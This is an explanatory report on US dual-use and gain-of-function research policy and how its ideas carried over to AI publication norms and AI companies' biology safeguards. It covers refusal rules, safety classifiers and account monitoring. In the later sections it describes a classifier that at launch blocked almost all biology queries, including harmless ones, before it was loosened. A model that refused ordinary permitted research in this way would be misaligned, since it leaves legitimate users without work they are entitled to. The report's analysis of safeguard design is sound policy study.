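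The Fink committee could use broad categories because research that fell into one was only discussed. An error at the edge of a category does much more harm when the result is a ban. Wain-Hobson overlooks this difference when he dismisses the complaint that the categories are too broad by noting that they come from the Fink Report, which has been public since 2004.

Wain-Hobson's argument about benefits is stronger. W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argued in the *Baltimore Sun* in August 2026 that gain-of-function research is essential for detecting, preventing and treating diseases that might cause a pandemic. In *Headwinds and harm*, Wain-Hobson replied that they had confused gain-of-function research in general with the dangerous kind, and he asked for one example of the dangerous kind leading to a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine.

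Defenders of the research can point out that it helps in choosing strains for vaccine stockpiles, but that falls short of the product Wain-Hobson asked for. They also argue that safer methods, such as computer models or weakened viruses, can suggest that a natural virus might become able to cause a pandemic but cannot prove it. The H5N1 debate had already raised the question of whether such proof is worth the danger, and the new policy answers it by denying the research funding.

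Some outside groups have focused on the policy's wording, and their responses suggest that agencies still have much to settle. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, described the policy to members of FASEB, a federation of biology societies, as a move from a limited list of pathogens to a focus on consequences. In September, RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommended that agencies adopt defined, objective criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research.

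The policy gives two deadlines for issuing guidance. One passage allows departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027, and another requires funding agencies to give institutions guidance within 120 days, by mid-November 2026. The review body is due within 90 days, by 18 October. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice issued on 28 July, uses the 120-day and 90-day deadlines.

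No agency appears to have published its guidance by early October. At the start of September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed projects that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research as paused until the agency set its own requirements. In August, NIH released a draft of a separate biosafety policy, which would extend the old recombinant DNA guidelines to all biohazards. The suspension ordered in May 2025 continues, and some projects have waited more than a year to learn which category they belong to.

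### How much research did the rules reach?

The 2026 policy is too new to judge, so the evidence has to come from earlier ones. P3CO should provide the best evidence because it sent specific proposals to a specific panel, but only a handful of proposals are known to have gone through it. HHS planned to identify approved projects publicly, but the website with that information is no longer active. The department did not release the panel's assessments or the number of proposals that scientists withdrew after a referral. It said confidentiality allowed reviewers to be candid.

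The panel may have reviewed few projects because few scientists wanted to do such work, in which case the panel was adequate, as supporters of the existing rules argued. The rules may also have discouraged scientists from proposing it. Or the NIH may have read the criteria narrowly and kept projects away from the panel, as critics believed it had done with the Wuhan study. The published record is not enough to tell these explanations apart.

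Government auditors supported part of the critics' case. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2013 that the United States had no national standards for designing, building or running high-containment laboratories. In a January 2023 audit, *HHS Could Improve Oversight of Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, GAO criticised HHS for, among other things, setting no standard for when a dangerous result was "reasonably anticipated", the test that determined which proposals the panel saw. The 2024 guidance defined the phrase, more than six years after P3CO began.

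The NSABB became an adviser on policy. It reported in 2016 on how the government should evaluate gain-of-function proposals and in 2023 on the rules as a whole. There is no public sign that officials brought it another pair of manuscripts like the H5N1 papers. Earlier controls may have been catching problems before publication, but it is at least as likely that nobody in government wanted to repeat the experience of 2012. The 2026 policy gives the board no role.

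Privately funded research is the clearest gap. Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, estimated in 2023 that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The select-agent laws, which covered 8,599 registered people and 226 registered organisations in 2023, apply there too, but they are not designed for deciding whether a new experiment on an unlisted microbe should happen.

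The 2026 policy extends some oversight to research without federal funding. An institution that takes any federal life-sciences money must now check all its research and report dangerous or potentially dangerous projects each year, whoever pays for them. It may treat the details as confidential business information. A company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow the rules and warned that it might not qualify for federal funds later if it doesn't. That warning matters little to a company that never intends to apply. Executive Order 14292 had called for a strategy on research without federal funding, but the policy leaves this to a working group.

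Strict funding rules could even widen this gap. The Congressional Research Service notes that scientists who lose federal support might move their experiments to private institutions or to countries with looser rules. There seems to be no good evidence yet on whether this has happened.

### What a search of 52,000 preprints found

Funding rules should also affect what scientists eventually publish. Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, looked for signs of dual-use research on bioRxiv, a website where biologists post papers before peer review. These preprints bypass any checks a journal might make.

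The researchers collected 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025 and used only the titles and abstracts. A keyword search for the names of dangerous agents and for technical and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent. The researchers took the 1,000 most recent and had a language model, GPT-4.1, score each one from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the DURC rules and three from the rules on enhanced pathogens. The researchers devised the other five to detect excessive technical detail. The model scored every paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average score reached 3 on any criterion.

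The model flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. Of these, 114 reached the threshold on a DURC criterion, 142 on an enhanced-pathogen criterion and 53 on a criterion for technical detail. Thirteen reached it on all three types of criterion.

The 23 percent figure applies only to papers that had already passed a search for words such as "Ebola". If the same share held for all 2,361 papers, the model would flag about 550, or roughly 1 percent of the whole collection. That estimate is a guess, because the most recent papers may differ from the rest.

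A flag also falls well short of a finding of DURC. A score of 3 required only "clear contextual evidence", such as the use of an animal that scientists often choose for transmission studies. The model's instructions included a worked example, a study comparing how H5N1 viruses from a person, a cow and a mountain lion spread among hamsters. The example's scores, including a 3 for enhancement, were high enough for a flag. But comparing viruses that already circulate is ordinary surveillance, and the title contains no sign that anyone enhanced them.

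The scoring was not very stable either. Sharma and colleagues measured how well the three runs agreed, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. By convention, 0.80 is the minimum for reliable conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. When a second model scored the screened papers, its average score across all criteria was 0.19, against 1.16 for GPT-4.1. This sixfold difference suggests that the number of flagged papers depends heavily on which model scores them. The paper also names some of the DURC criteria inconsistently, so it is hard to know exactly what a few of the scores measure.

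As a check, the researchers had GPT-4.1 score 500 bioRxiv papers that had failed the keyword search and 500 random preprints from a site that mostly carries physics, mathematics and computer science. It gave both groups scores close to zero, so the method can tell pathogen research from other research. Finding out whether it can also tell worrying pathogen research from the ordinary kind would require a large set of papers judged by human experts.

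Sharma and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They do not claim that the flagged papers are dangerous or that their authors were careless, and they note that abstracts leave out the methods, where the most sensitive details usually are. They suggest modest remedies, such as a checkbox for authors to flag preprints that raise dual-use concerns.

A more basic limit for US policy is that the study did not record who funded each project, where the work took place, or whether a committee had reviewed it. Scientists worldwide post on bioRxiv, and according to the paper, fewer than 25 countries have formal DURC oversight. A flagged preprint might come from a laboratory that no US rule covers, or from one where reviewers examined the project and rightly approved it. The study therefore cannot show that the rules failed, only that research close to their subject matter is openly available.

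### Prevented misuse leaves no record

When no attack occurs, it is hard to tell whether a policy stopped someone from building a weapon or nobody wanted to build one. No known biological attack has used the results of the H5N1 papers, which the journals published in full. That is mildly reassuring about those two papers, but such attacks are so rare that a decade without one would be likely under good rules, bad rules or none. The research that the rules deter is nearly as hard to measure, because scientists leave no record when they decide not to propose an experiment.

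For most of the period since 2012, the government did not publish enough for outsiders to check even whether the reviews happened, what they changed and how many cases they missed. The 2026 policy could improve this, since the review body must report publicly each year on its recommendations and may audit a sample of the proposals that scientists declared safe. Every US policy since 2012 has relied on scientists to recognise dangerous research in their own work. If the review body publishes the share of those declarations that turn out to be wrong, that figure would directly measure how well they do so.

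## How did ideas from biosecurity reach AI research?

AI researchers began to debate seriously whether to withhold their own results in 2018 and 2019, just after the US government resumed funding for gain-of-function research. Some cited biology as a precedent. Others made similar choices for reasons they took from computer security or perhaps worked out themselves.

The best evidence of borrowing is an AI paper or policy that cites the biological rules and adapts them. Shared vocabulary is weaker evidence, because terms such as "dual use" have a history outside biology. People and funders who worked in both fields could have carried ideas across, but that doesn't show they did. Similar practices alone are very weak evidence, because anyone who discovers something dangerous will probably think of delaying publication or telling only a few people, whether or not they have heard of the NSABB.

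### The 2018 report on malicious use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains an early explicit reference to the biological debate. The report grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017 and has 26 authors. It covers attacks on computers, physical attacks with machines such as drones, and political manipulation, but has no section on biological weapons.

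AI researchers usually published their methods and often their code. Brundage and colleagues asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. They also worried that companies would use security as an excuse to protect commercial secrets, so they wanted anyone who restricted a result to publicly explain why. They gave the debate over gain-of-function research as a model for the discussion they considered "healthy and necessary".

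This praise was for the argument, not the resulting rules, which still included no system for sharing findings like the H5N1 details. Brundage and colleagues also called risk assessment before publication the norm in biotechnology, which is too generous given how loosely journals had organised their reviews.

The report looked mostly to computer security for practical methods, citing it as an example of a field with more mature ways of handling dual-use problems. It recommended importing best practices from such fields, most clearly red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses.

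One of the report's headings, "Promoting a Culture of Responsibility", contains a phrase that Elias Zerhouni used at the NSABB's first meeting in 2005. The wording may come from him, but the section cites neither him nor the board, and the phrase is common enough that the match could be a coincidence.

### GPT-2 and staged release

OpenAI faced the question in practice a year later. In February 2019 its *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, a model that had learned to predict the next word in a large collection of web pages and could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights (the 1.5 billion numbers it learned in training).

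OpenAI called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. In the announcement, it also named biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long debates about publishing research that people could misuse. It did not mention DURC or the NSABB, so the documented link to biology is only a general one.

In May OpenAI released a version with 345 million parameters, or learned numbers, and shared larger versions with partners who were studying the risks. This approach, which it called staged release, gave people time to look for problems before each new step. OpenAI released the full model in November. By then it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although one group of partners had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a survey, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for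 the next smaller version, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger.

In 2011, the NSABB asked for the methods to be cut from the flu papers. OpenAI instead described its methods and held back mainly the finished product, which is closer to publishing an experiment while keeping the virus in the laboratory.

Machine-learning researchers seem to find this kind of restriction easier to accept. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 of them in autumn 2019. While 84 percent thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 percent thought they must always share the trained model. Fifty-nine percent supported reviewing work before publication if it had some chance of harmful effects. Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part, so these figures may overstate support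 if people who cared about such questions were more likely to answer.

Many researchers criticised OpenAI. Some accused it of exaggerating the danger to attract attention, and others suggested it rename itself "ClosedAI", as the law professor Rebecca Crootof recounted in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). Two master's students at Brown University replicated the model and published their version to show that withholding it was futile.

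Other developers followed OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, a company that makes AI tools, limited its release of a chatbot. Researchers in Seattle at first withheld the largest version of Grover, a model they had built to write fake news so they could study how to detect it. Crootof reports that they based this decision partly on OpenAI's argument. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, replicated GPT-2 and planned to release it, but changed his mind to support responsible norms. According to an OpenAI timeline, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also discussed the need for such norms. The practice was now spreading between AI groups, so later developers could copy it without knowing anything about biology.

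There were also personal links between the 2018 report and GPT-2. At least three people at OpenAI (Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei) signed both the company's GPT-2 announcement and the report, which contained the passage on gain-of-function research. Clark and Amodei later co-founded Anthropic. Seven of the report's authors worked at the Oxford institute directed by Nick Bostrom, who had introduced the term "information hazard". Another, Helen Toner, worked for the Open Philanthropy Project, a foundation that funded work on both biosecurity and AI risk. These connections make it likely that people at OpenAI knew about the biological debate, but they don't show that it determined how the company released GPT-2.

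### The stronger influence of computer security

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) gives the most detailed account of where the GPT-2 debate got its ideas. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe, who also co-wrote the 2018 report, found that people on both sides had borrowed heavily from arguments about software flaws. The central practice was responsible or coordinated disclosure, which means telling the software's maker about a flaw before telling the public. Horvitz's team later followed this practice with its protein study.

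OpenAI took the term and the idea of releasing in stages, while its critics took the arguments for openness. Rowan Zellers and the rest of the Grover team argued that malicious people could easily build their own models, that knowledge of an attack helps defenders prepare, and that secrecy gives poor protection. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he accepted that it posed dangers but treated them as a reason for openness, as in security research. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that OpenAI had delayed for several months when software researchers often wait about one month.

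The Fink committee had defended the mousepox paper in much the same way as Zellers defended Grover. But Shevlane and Dafoe, who interviewed both Zellers and Gokaslan, found that Zellers had taken his argument from software, not biology. They also doubted that the lessons from software would carry over to AI, because a software maker can often repair a flaw within weeks, and many harms from AI cannot be repaired that way.

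Other fields had a smaller influence. Brundage and colleagues suggested studying how governments had handled chemicals, nuclear technology and cryptography. They treated cryptography largely as a warning, because governments had found it hard to control encryption and network security tools through export rules such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. AI, like cryptography, consists of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses, so Brundage and colleagues feared that governments would apply the same controls to it by default.

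The nuclear comparison is weaker still. A bomb requires uranium or plutonium, which are rare and closely monitored, and usually the resources of a state, whereas individuals can copy and adapt an AI model once its developer has released it. Nuclear secrecy may have made the idea of dangerous knowledge familiar, but the main controls on nuclear weapons depend on a scarce material, and AI has no equivalent.

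### What the advocates of publication norms took from biology

In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) wrote that their discussion drew substantially on established practices in biology and computer security. They also cited work by Ronald Atlas, the microbiologist who wrote about research security after the anthrax letters.

Whittlestone and Ovadya separated a publication decision into what to release, when to release it and who should receive it. The NSABB's 2007 framework had given authors similar options, but Whittlestone and Ovadya did not cite the board, so the similarity does not establish that they drew on its work.

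Their explicit borrowings from biology were more limited. They pointed to the classification of microbes by risk level, a biosafety practice that mainly prevents accidents. They also suggested assessing AI projects before work begins, and their example was the ethics board that protects participants in medical studies. The Fink committee's proposed review for misuse would have been a closer precedent. They used biology mostly as proof that a field could build institutions for such decisions.

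Their analysis also suggests why the GPT-2 debate differed from the one over H5N1. People disagreed about how the harm from misuse compared with the harm of concentrating power in a few laboratories, whether restriction would work if another group soon published the same thing, and how soon much more dangerous systems would arrive. Someone who expected them soon might support restricting GPT-2 as practice, even if GPT-2 itself was fairly harmless. OpenAI described its release as a test case for future models, whereas the NSABB acted because its members thought the two flu papers themselves were dangerous.

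### How "dual use" changed its meaning

The phrase "dual use" took on a broader meaning in AI research. Brundage and colleagues applied it to AI as a whole, both in the arms-control sense of civilian technology with military uses and in the broader sense of anything that can be used for good or harm.

Almost any useful tool meets such a broad definition. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, give the example of a kitchen knife, which people use in many crimes although nobody would hold the manufacturer responsible. They suggest reserving the term for technology with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. That restores one condition of the DURC definition but leaves out the requirement that misuse need little or no modification.

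A 2022 drug discovery experiment by Fabio Urbina and three colleagues, described in *Dual use of artificial intelligence-powered drug discovery*, came closer to meeting that requirement. They used a model built for designing medicines to design toxic molecules instead, and withheld details that would have helped others repeat the work. Like the NSABB in 2011, they wanted people to know that something was possible without learning how to do it. Filippa Lentzos, a co-author, studies biological weapons policy, so the team knew the biosecurity debate. But the work concerned chemistry, which has its own history of weapons control, and it took place on a computer. A model's prediction that a molecule is toxic does not show that anyone could make it or that it would work as predicted.

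In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI used the term "dual-use foundation model" for a model that was trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters, and performed well at tasks that could threaten security. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025) that one concern was that such a model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

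The order also required developers to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if the training used more than 10²³ computing operations. Like the old DURC list of 15 agents, this threshold was easy to apply but only a rough guide to danger. The Trump administration revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the reporting requirement.

The order's drafters may not have been following DURC policy when they used the term "dual-use", since export-control lawyers had used it for decades. The order also differed from DURC policy in covering models that many people could use for purposes their developers had never considered, whereas DURC reviewers assessed what a particular experiment was likely to produce.

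### DURC rewritten for language models

Grinbaum and Adomaitis made the most direct attempt to transfer the biological rules to AI. They wrote a language-model equivalent of each of the NSABB's seven categories of research.

| NSABB category | Equivalent for language models |
|---|---|
| Makes an agent more harmful | Helps produce persuasive disinformation, fake images or stronger cyberattacks |
| Disrupts immunity or a vaccine | Outpaces fact-checking, content moderation and other defences |
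| Resists treatment or evades detection | Behaves in ways that developers cannot predict or detect |
| Makes an agent spread more easily | Disguises malicious code and produces harmful text faster than people can control it |
| Changes which hosts an agent can infect | Makes attacks cheap enough for more people to carry out |
| Makes a population more susceptible | Makes society more dependent on text written by AI |
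| Creates a new agent or restores an extinct one | Develops new abilities that lead to new kinds of harm |

Some of these equivalents are strained. A biological agent that can infect new hosts threatens more victims, but the AI equivalent is a larger number of attackers. Susceptibility to infection is a physical condition that only loosely resembles dependence on AI text.

A larger problem is that Grinbaum and Adomaitis apply DURC too broadly, concluding that it should cover powerful generative AI research in general. The category was useful because it was narrow, and it would lose that advantage if it included nearly every advanced language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis also overstate the precedent's authority by describing the NSABB as governing high-risk research, although it could only advise, and they get its name wrong.

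They are more careful about enforcement, acknowledging that DURC rules work mainly through government funding, while private companies pay for most large language models. They also concede that the board's recommendations had little lasting effect on science. They therefore defend the label mainly on political grounds, arguing that it would show that society recognises the technology's importance and would give scientists and politicians a common framework. That benefit is modest, and a familiar label could do harm if people assumed that effective rules came with it.

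Their practical recommendations include tests for intentional abuse, independent red teaming, better training data and hidden watermarks in AI text. They also warn against filtering so heavily that a model's language becomes sterile. Most of these measures make sense without DURC policy, and some have no counterpart in it.

Grinbaum and Adomaitis also see dual-use concerns in the companies' own statements. They cite OpenAI's 2023 commitments, which mentioned biological and cyber risks, and an Anthropic study of whether language models could help people design biological weapons. These statements show a shared concern but not where it came from, because a company can worry about biological weapons without having read any policy on dual-use research.

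### Capabilities of concern

The best-documented transfer came from biosecurity specialists who also worked on AI and cited the rules they were adapting. Thomas Inglesby, who had questioned the benefits of the H5N1 papers before the Senate in 2012, was a senior author on the 2025 paper by Pannu and colleagues. Doni Bloomfield, another author, later proposed the biosecurity data levels. Pannu and colleagues cite the Fink Report, the NSABB's published explanation of its advice on H5N1 and the 2024 policy on DURC and enhanced pathogens.

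Pannu and colleagues started with the types of research that the 2024 policy covered. For each type, they gave examples of AI abilities that might achieve a similar result, calling each a "capability of concern". They regarded only one of these abilities, generating viral variants that can evade immunity, as fully realised and scientifically validated.

They proposed testing models for these abilities rather than for knowledge of particular pathogens. Lists of organisms give clear rules, but they cannot cover new threats and may make people less watchful. They also wanted evaluators to begin with abilities that could help cause a pandemic, because a contagious disease can do far more damage than a toxin. Their proposal is narrower than Grinbaum and Adomaitis's and closer to the original purpose of DURC.

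This approach may suit AI better than laboratory biology in one respect. An evaluator can test a finished model repeatedly before its release, whereas a committee reviewing a proposed experiment has to predict the result, which the mousepox researchers failed to do. Pannu and colleagues also wanted developers to set thresholds in advance and decide what they would do if a model crossed one. The DURC definition had no such thresholds.

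Testing a model is harder when it designs biological material, because someone may have to make the design to find out whether it works. If the design is dangerous, the test could cause an accident. Pannu and colleagues note that the US government had asked for harmless substitutes, an approach that Ikonomova's team later used with redesigned proteins.

The paper also suggests that AI companies had not fully adopted this approach by early 2025. Pannu and colleagues thought OpenAI's risk framework was beginning to move towards specific biological capabilities, while Anthropic's threshold, as they understood it, depended on how well a model answered questions about biological weapons in general. More than 100 people, many of them academics who develop biological AI models, had separately promised to evaluate their systems before release. But their statement was as vague as the journal editors'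 statement of 2003, because it did not define the dangerous capabilities they would look for.

US policy has since followed only part of this reasoning. The 2026 rules on pathogen research also focus on results instead of a list of agents, but they largely exempt computer-only work. A federally funded team can therefore build a model that designs new biological agents without running the pre-release tests that Pannu and colleagues recommended.

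## Do AI refusals follow the logic of dual-use research policy?

The US rules on pathogen research largely exempt work done only on computers, so AI companies mostly decide for themselves which biology questions their models will answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published a good deal about how they decide, and their written rules look much like those for pathogen research. But the filters that enforce the companies' rules can block much more, and a scientist who is blocked has less chance to contest the decision than Fouchier and Kawaoka had.

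### From a written rule to a blocked answer

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, included the rule "Don't provide information hazards", according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. A reposted news report, *Openai model spec behavior rules guidelines artificial intelligence*, gives the fuller wording. A model was not to give instructions for creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, but by default it was to provide information that had other reasonable uses or was generally easy to find online. The example of an acceptable question was about the US select agents.

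The Fink committee defended the mousepox paper with a similar argument about published knowledge. Bostrom's objection to that argument is stronger for language models, because they are good at finding and connecting scattered facts.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists biological weapons among its red lines, so OpenAI's models should never help anyone create them, in any product. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company had by then tried to make the document cover every reason a model should refuse, which is more than the journal editors offered in their 2003 statement.

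Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids customers to use its models for work on biological weapons. A separate item forbids using them to modify or design an agent to change its lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection and medical countermeasures. That item covers most of the Fink Report's seven experiments of concern, but not changing which species a pathogen can infect. The policy gives no source for the list, and anyone worried about pathogens would probably arrive at these properties anyway. The policy also lets Anthropic agree to different restrictions with some government customers.

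Developers then train their models to follow the rules. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025), OpenAI says its models should refuse explicitly harmful requests. For dual-use requests, such as questions about virology experiments or genetic engineering, the models should explain the subject in general terms and leave out actionable steps. OpenAI regards detailed instructions and help with failed laboratory work as the risky part.

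This closely resembles the redaction the NSABB requested for the H5N1 papers in 2011, and like that redaction, it does little against people who can work out the steps themselves.

Training sometimes fails, so both companies also use safety classifiers. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains how Anthropic built one for Claude Fable 5, a highly capable model it released to the public in June 2026. Staff write a "constitution", a set of rules that separates protected content from allowed content. They use those rules to produce training examples for a smaller model, which then checks Fable's conversations. When this classifier detects a protected biology task or a harmful answer, the system sends the request to Claude Opus 5, so the user still gets a response, but from a model with weaker biological abilities. OpenAI's 2025 post describes a blunter system that blocks the response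 and starts an automated review, with human reviewers when needed.

A developer can also act earlier, by removing hazardous texts from the training data. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2 did this with viral sequences. Filtering is harder for a language model, because relevant knowledge is spread through ordinary textbooks and papers. Removing all of it would take out a lot of useful biology, but if some is left in, the model might be able to work out the rest. Filtering also affects every user. A company can relax a classifier for a vaccine laboratory, but it would have to train the model again to supply the missing knowledge. Neither OpenAI's post nor Anthropic's lists data filtering among its safeguards.

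Finally, the companies monitor accounts. OpenAI may suspend a user and, in egregious cases, notify law enforcement. Anthropic may warn, limit or ban a user. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations to find attempts to defeat the first filter, and pays outsiders who report weaknesses. Account checks matter because a single biology request can look legitimate while serving a dangerous project. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* makes this point about a group of users whom Anthropic cut off. The Korea Times' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program* (2026) reports some scepticism about Anthropic's description of such cases.

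### The two systems compared

The H5N1 dispute makes a useful comparison because the NSABB's reasoning is unusually well documented.

| | The NSABB and the H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | A biology request to Claude Fable, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object of judgement | Two finished manuscripts | One request and its answer, and sometimes the pattern of an account's use |
| Decision-maker | Authors and editors, on the advice of an outside board | Software, applying rules the company wrote |
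| Benefits | The board weighed them for each paper | The company weighs them when it sets the rules |
| Objections | The authors revised their papers and answered questions at a second meeting | The user can send feedback or apply for vetted access |
| Reversal | Editors could release withheld details later, but could not recall published ones | The company can loosen or tighten the rules, but cannot recall an answer |

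The first row matters more than it may seem to. A reviewer can read a whole manuscript and ask what it adds to the literature, but a language model can combine several papers into an answer that none of them contains, adapt it to the user's equipment, and suggest changes when the first attempt fails. Each of those papers might have passed an NSABB review on its own. A rule that restricted only hazardous findings would therefore miss some hazardous help, which is a good reason for AI rules to cover more than the biological ones do.

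Another difference, however, could justify a developer being more lenient than an editor in any single case. A journal article reaches every reader at once and stays available, while an AI's answer goes to the person who asked. Any attacker can use a dangerous method that an editor wrongly publishes. If a filter wrongly lets one through, the mistake does harm only if that user is malicious or shares the answer with someone who is.

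### Blocking a field instead of a finding

Anthropic was far less lenient when it launched Fable 5, blocking almost all biology queries, as it acknowledged two months later. It had drawn the boundary widely enough to include what it called a "safety margin" of content that was very likely harmless. After the company moved the boundary in August, the classifier still caught requests that Anthropic considered dual-use, including those about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

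Those are fields of research, and DURC was defined narrowly to avoid restricting whole fields. Work on making insulin in microbes falls well outside that definition, but a question about it would probably have gone to the weaker model when Fable 5 launched. So Anthropic's written policy, which lists dangerous properties, follows the logic of DURC fairly well, while the filter that enforces it follows the much older and broader idea of dual use.

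Anthropic attributes this mostly to time constraints. Separating harmful from harmless requests takes many rounds of testing, and the company said waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including the many people who never ask about biology. A classifier also has to decide in moments, without the grant application or laboratory safety record that a human committee could read.

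The two companies also seem to be guarding against different people. OpenAI's post mentions highly skilled attackers, but its practice of explaining without instructing is aimed at novices, as is its "High" risk threshold, which concerns help for people with only basic training. Anthropic's post emphasises "sophisticated actors" and cites an American intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. Withholding the steps makes sense against a novice, but a trained virologist in a state programme may not need them and could gain more from the expert discussion that OpenAI's rule allows. Concern about state programmes is therefore a reason to block more than instructions.

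But a state programme also has its own experts and other sources of help, so blocking it from one model may achieve less. Anthropic answers that Fable 5 could give such people capabilities they could not find elsewhere. If that is right, the wide filter is easier to defend, but only while no comparable model is available without one.

### Who decides, and who can object

The NSABB could only advise, and the US government needed journals to cooperate. An AI company can enforce its rule without anyone else's cooperation because the user gets the answer from the company's own system.

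AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders assesses the remaining risks of a high-risk launch and advises management, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI has also consulted biosecurity specialists and worked with government institutes in the United States and Britain. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on its rewritten biology rules, but neither company's post describes an outside body with a vote.

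Critics of the H5N1 process saw a conflict of interest in the NIH's role. Anthropic also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which outside biologists may use its best model for research while doing biological research itself. In September 2026 it confirmed that it runs a laboratory for physical biology work, and it had earlier bought Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, as The Korea Times reported. A spokesperson said the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery.

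There is no sign that Anthropic has used the filter to hold back competitors, and it presumably loses money when the filter blocks customers, which gives it a reason to loosen the filter. That reason doesn't cancel out the incentive to hold back competitors, because the company could be too slow to admit rival researchers and also too quick to weaken safeguards for everyone else. An outside reviewer would help with both problems.

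A company weighs benefits when it sets its rule for refusals. Anthropic accepted a high number of wrongly blocked requests because it thought misuse of Fable in biology could be catastrophic. The classifier then sorts a question about a new malaria drug by its content, however many lives the drug might save. The NSABB, by contrast, considered what each H5N1 paper might contribute.

One Anthropic programme does weigh benefits project by project. Anthropic says it judges applicants to AI for Science, which gives researchers free credits to use Claude, on scientific merit, potential impact, technical feasibility and whether the research could enable harm. This is quite close to the reviews the Fink committee had in mind. But the programme does not give access to non-public models, so a project can pass the review and still lack restricted abilities it might need.

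Blocked users also have less opportunity to object than Fouchier, who could revise his paper and defend it in person. A biologist whose request triggers the classifier can send feedback, which Anthropic invites, or apply for vetted access. The application concerns the person and the institution, and does not lead to a review of the blocked request. Under Anthropic's usage policy, running into a block is not in itself a violation, which protects the user from an unfair accusation but also means that nobody has to justify the block.

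AI restrictions are easier to reverse than decisions to publish. Anthropic loosened the Fable 5 filter within two months and could tighten it again the next day if it saw misuse, whereas a journal cannot take back an article it has printed. A cautious start is more acceptable when the company can easily correct it. Whether it is fair to the people blocked depends on how quickly the company does so, and Anthropic loosened the filter for patients and students well before it did for research biologists.

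### The same model with different safeguards

HHS gave up on sharing the H5N1 details selectively because of the work involved, such as vetting applicants and enforcing the terms. An AI company already does much of that work as part of its ordinary business. The model stays on computers the company or its partners control, every customer has an account, and the company can close the account of a customer who breaks the rules.

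Anthropic's September 2026 announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, describes such an arrangement. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which passes questions about life-sciences research and development to the company's Opus models. Mythos is available only to vetted users. Its biology version has safeguards designed for professional research, and all the other safeguards stay in place. Anthropic kept this design for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

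Two people can therefore send the same question to the same underlying model and get different help. This resembles the Corson committee's grey area between classified and open information, except that a private company built it for its own product.

Anthropic introduced access for biologists in stages. In June 2026 it was planning to give selected researchers Fable 5 without its biology and chemistry safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*. By September it had enrolled the first participants in a Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, and by November researchers could apply to use Mythos 5.2 through the program. Anthropic said in 2025 that before exempting users from its classifiers, staff manually checked whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it complied with company policies, and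 how well it protected information. By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos conversations for 30 days for safety monitoring.

The parallel programme for cybersecurity is more finely divided, with three levels of access since October 2026, according to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards*. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* separates two kinds of blocked activity for the company's Opus and Sonnet models. Users cannot apply through the programme to write ransomware, because it has almost no legitimate use, but verified professionals can apply to develop tools for attacking a system, because these can help its defenders. The 2026 policy on pathogen research similarly separates banned work from borderline work.

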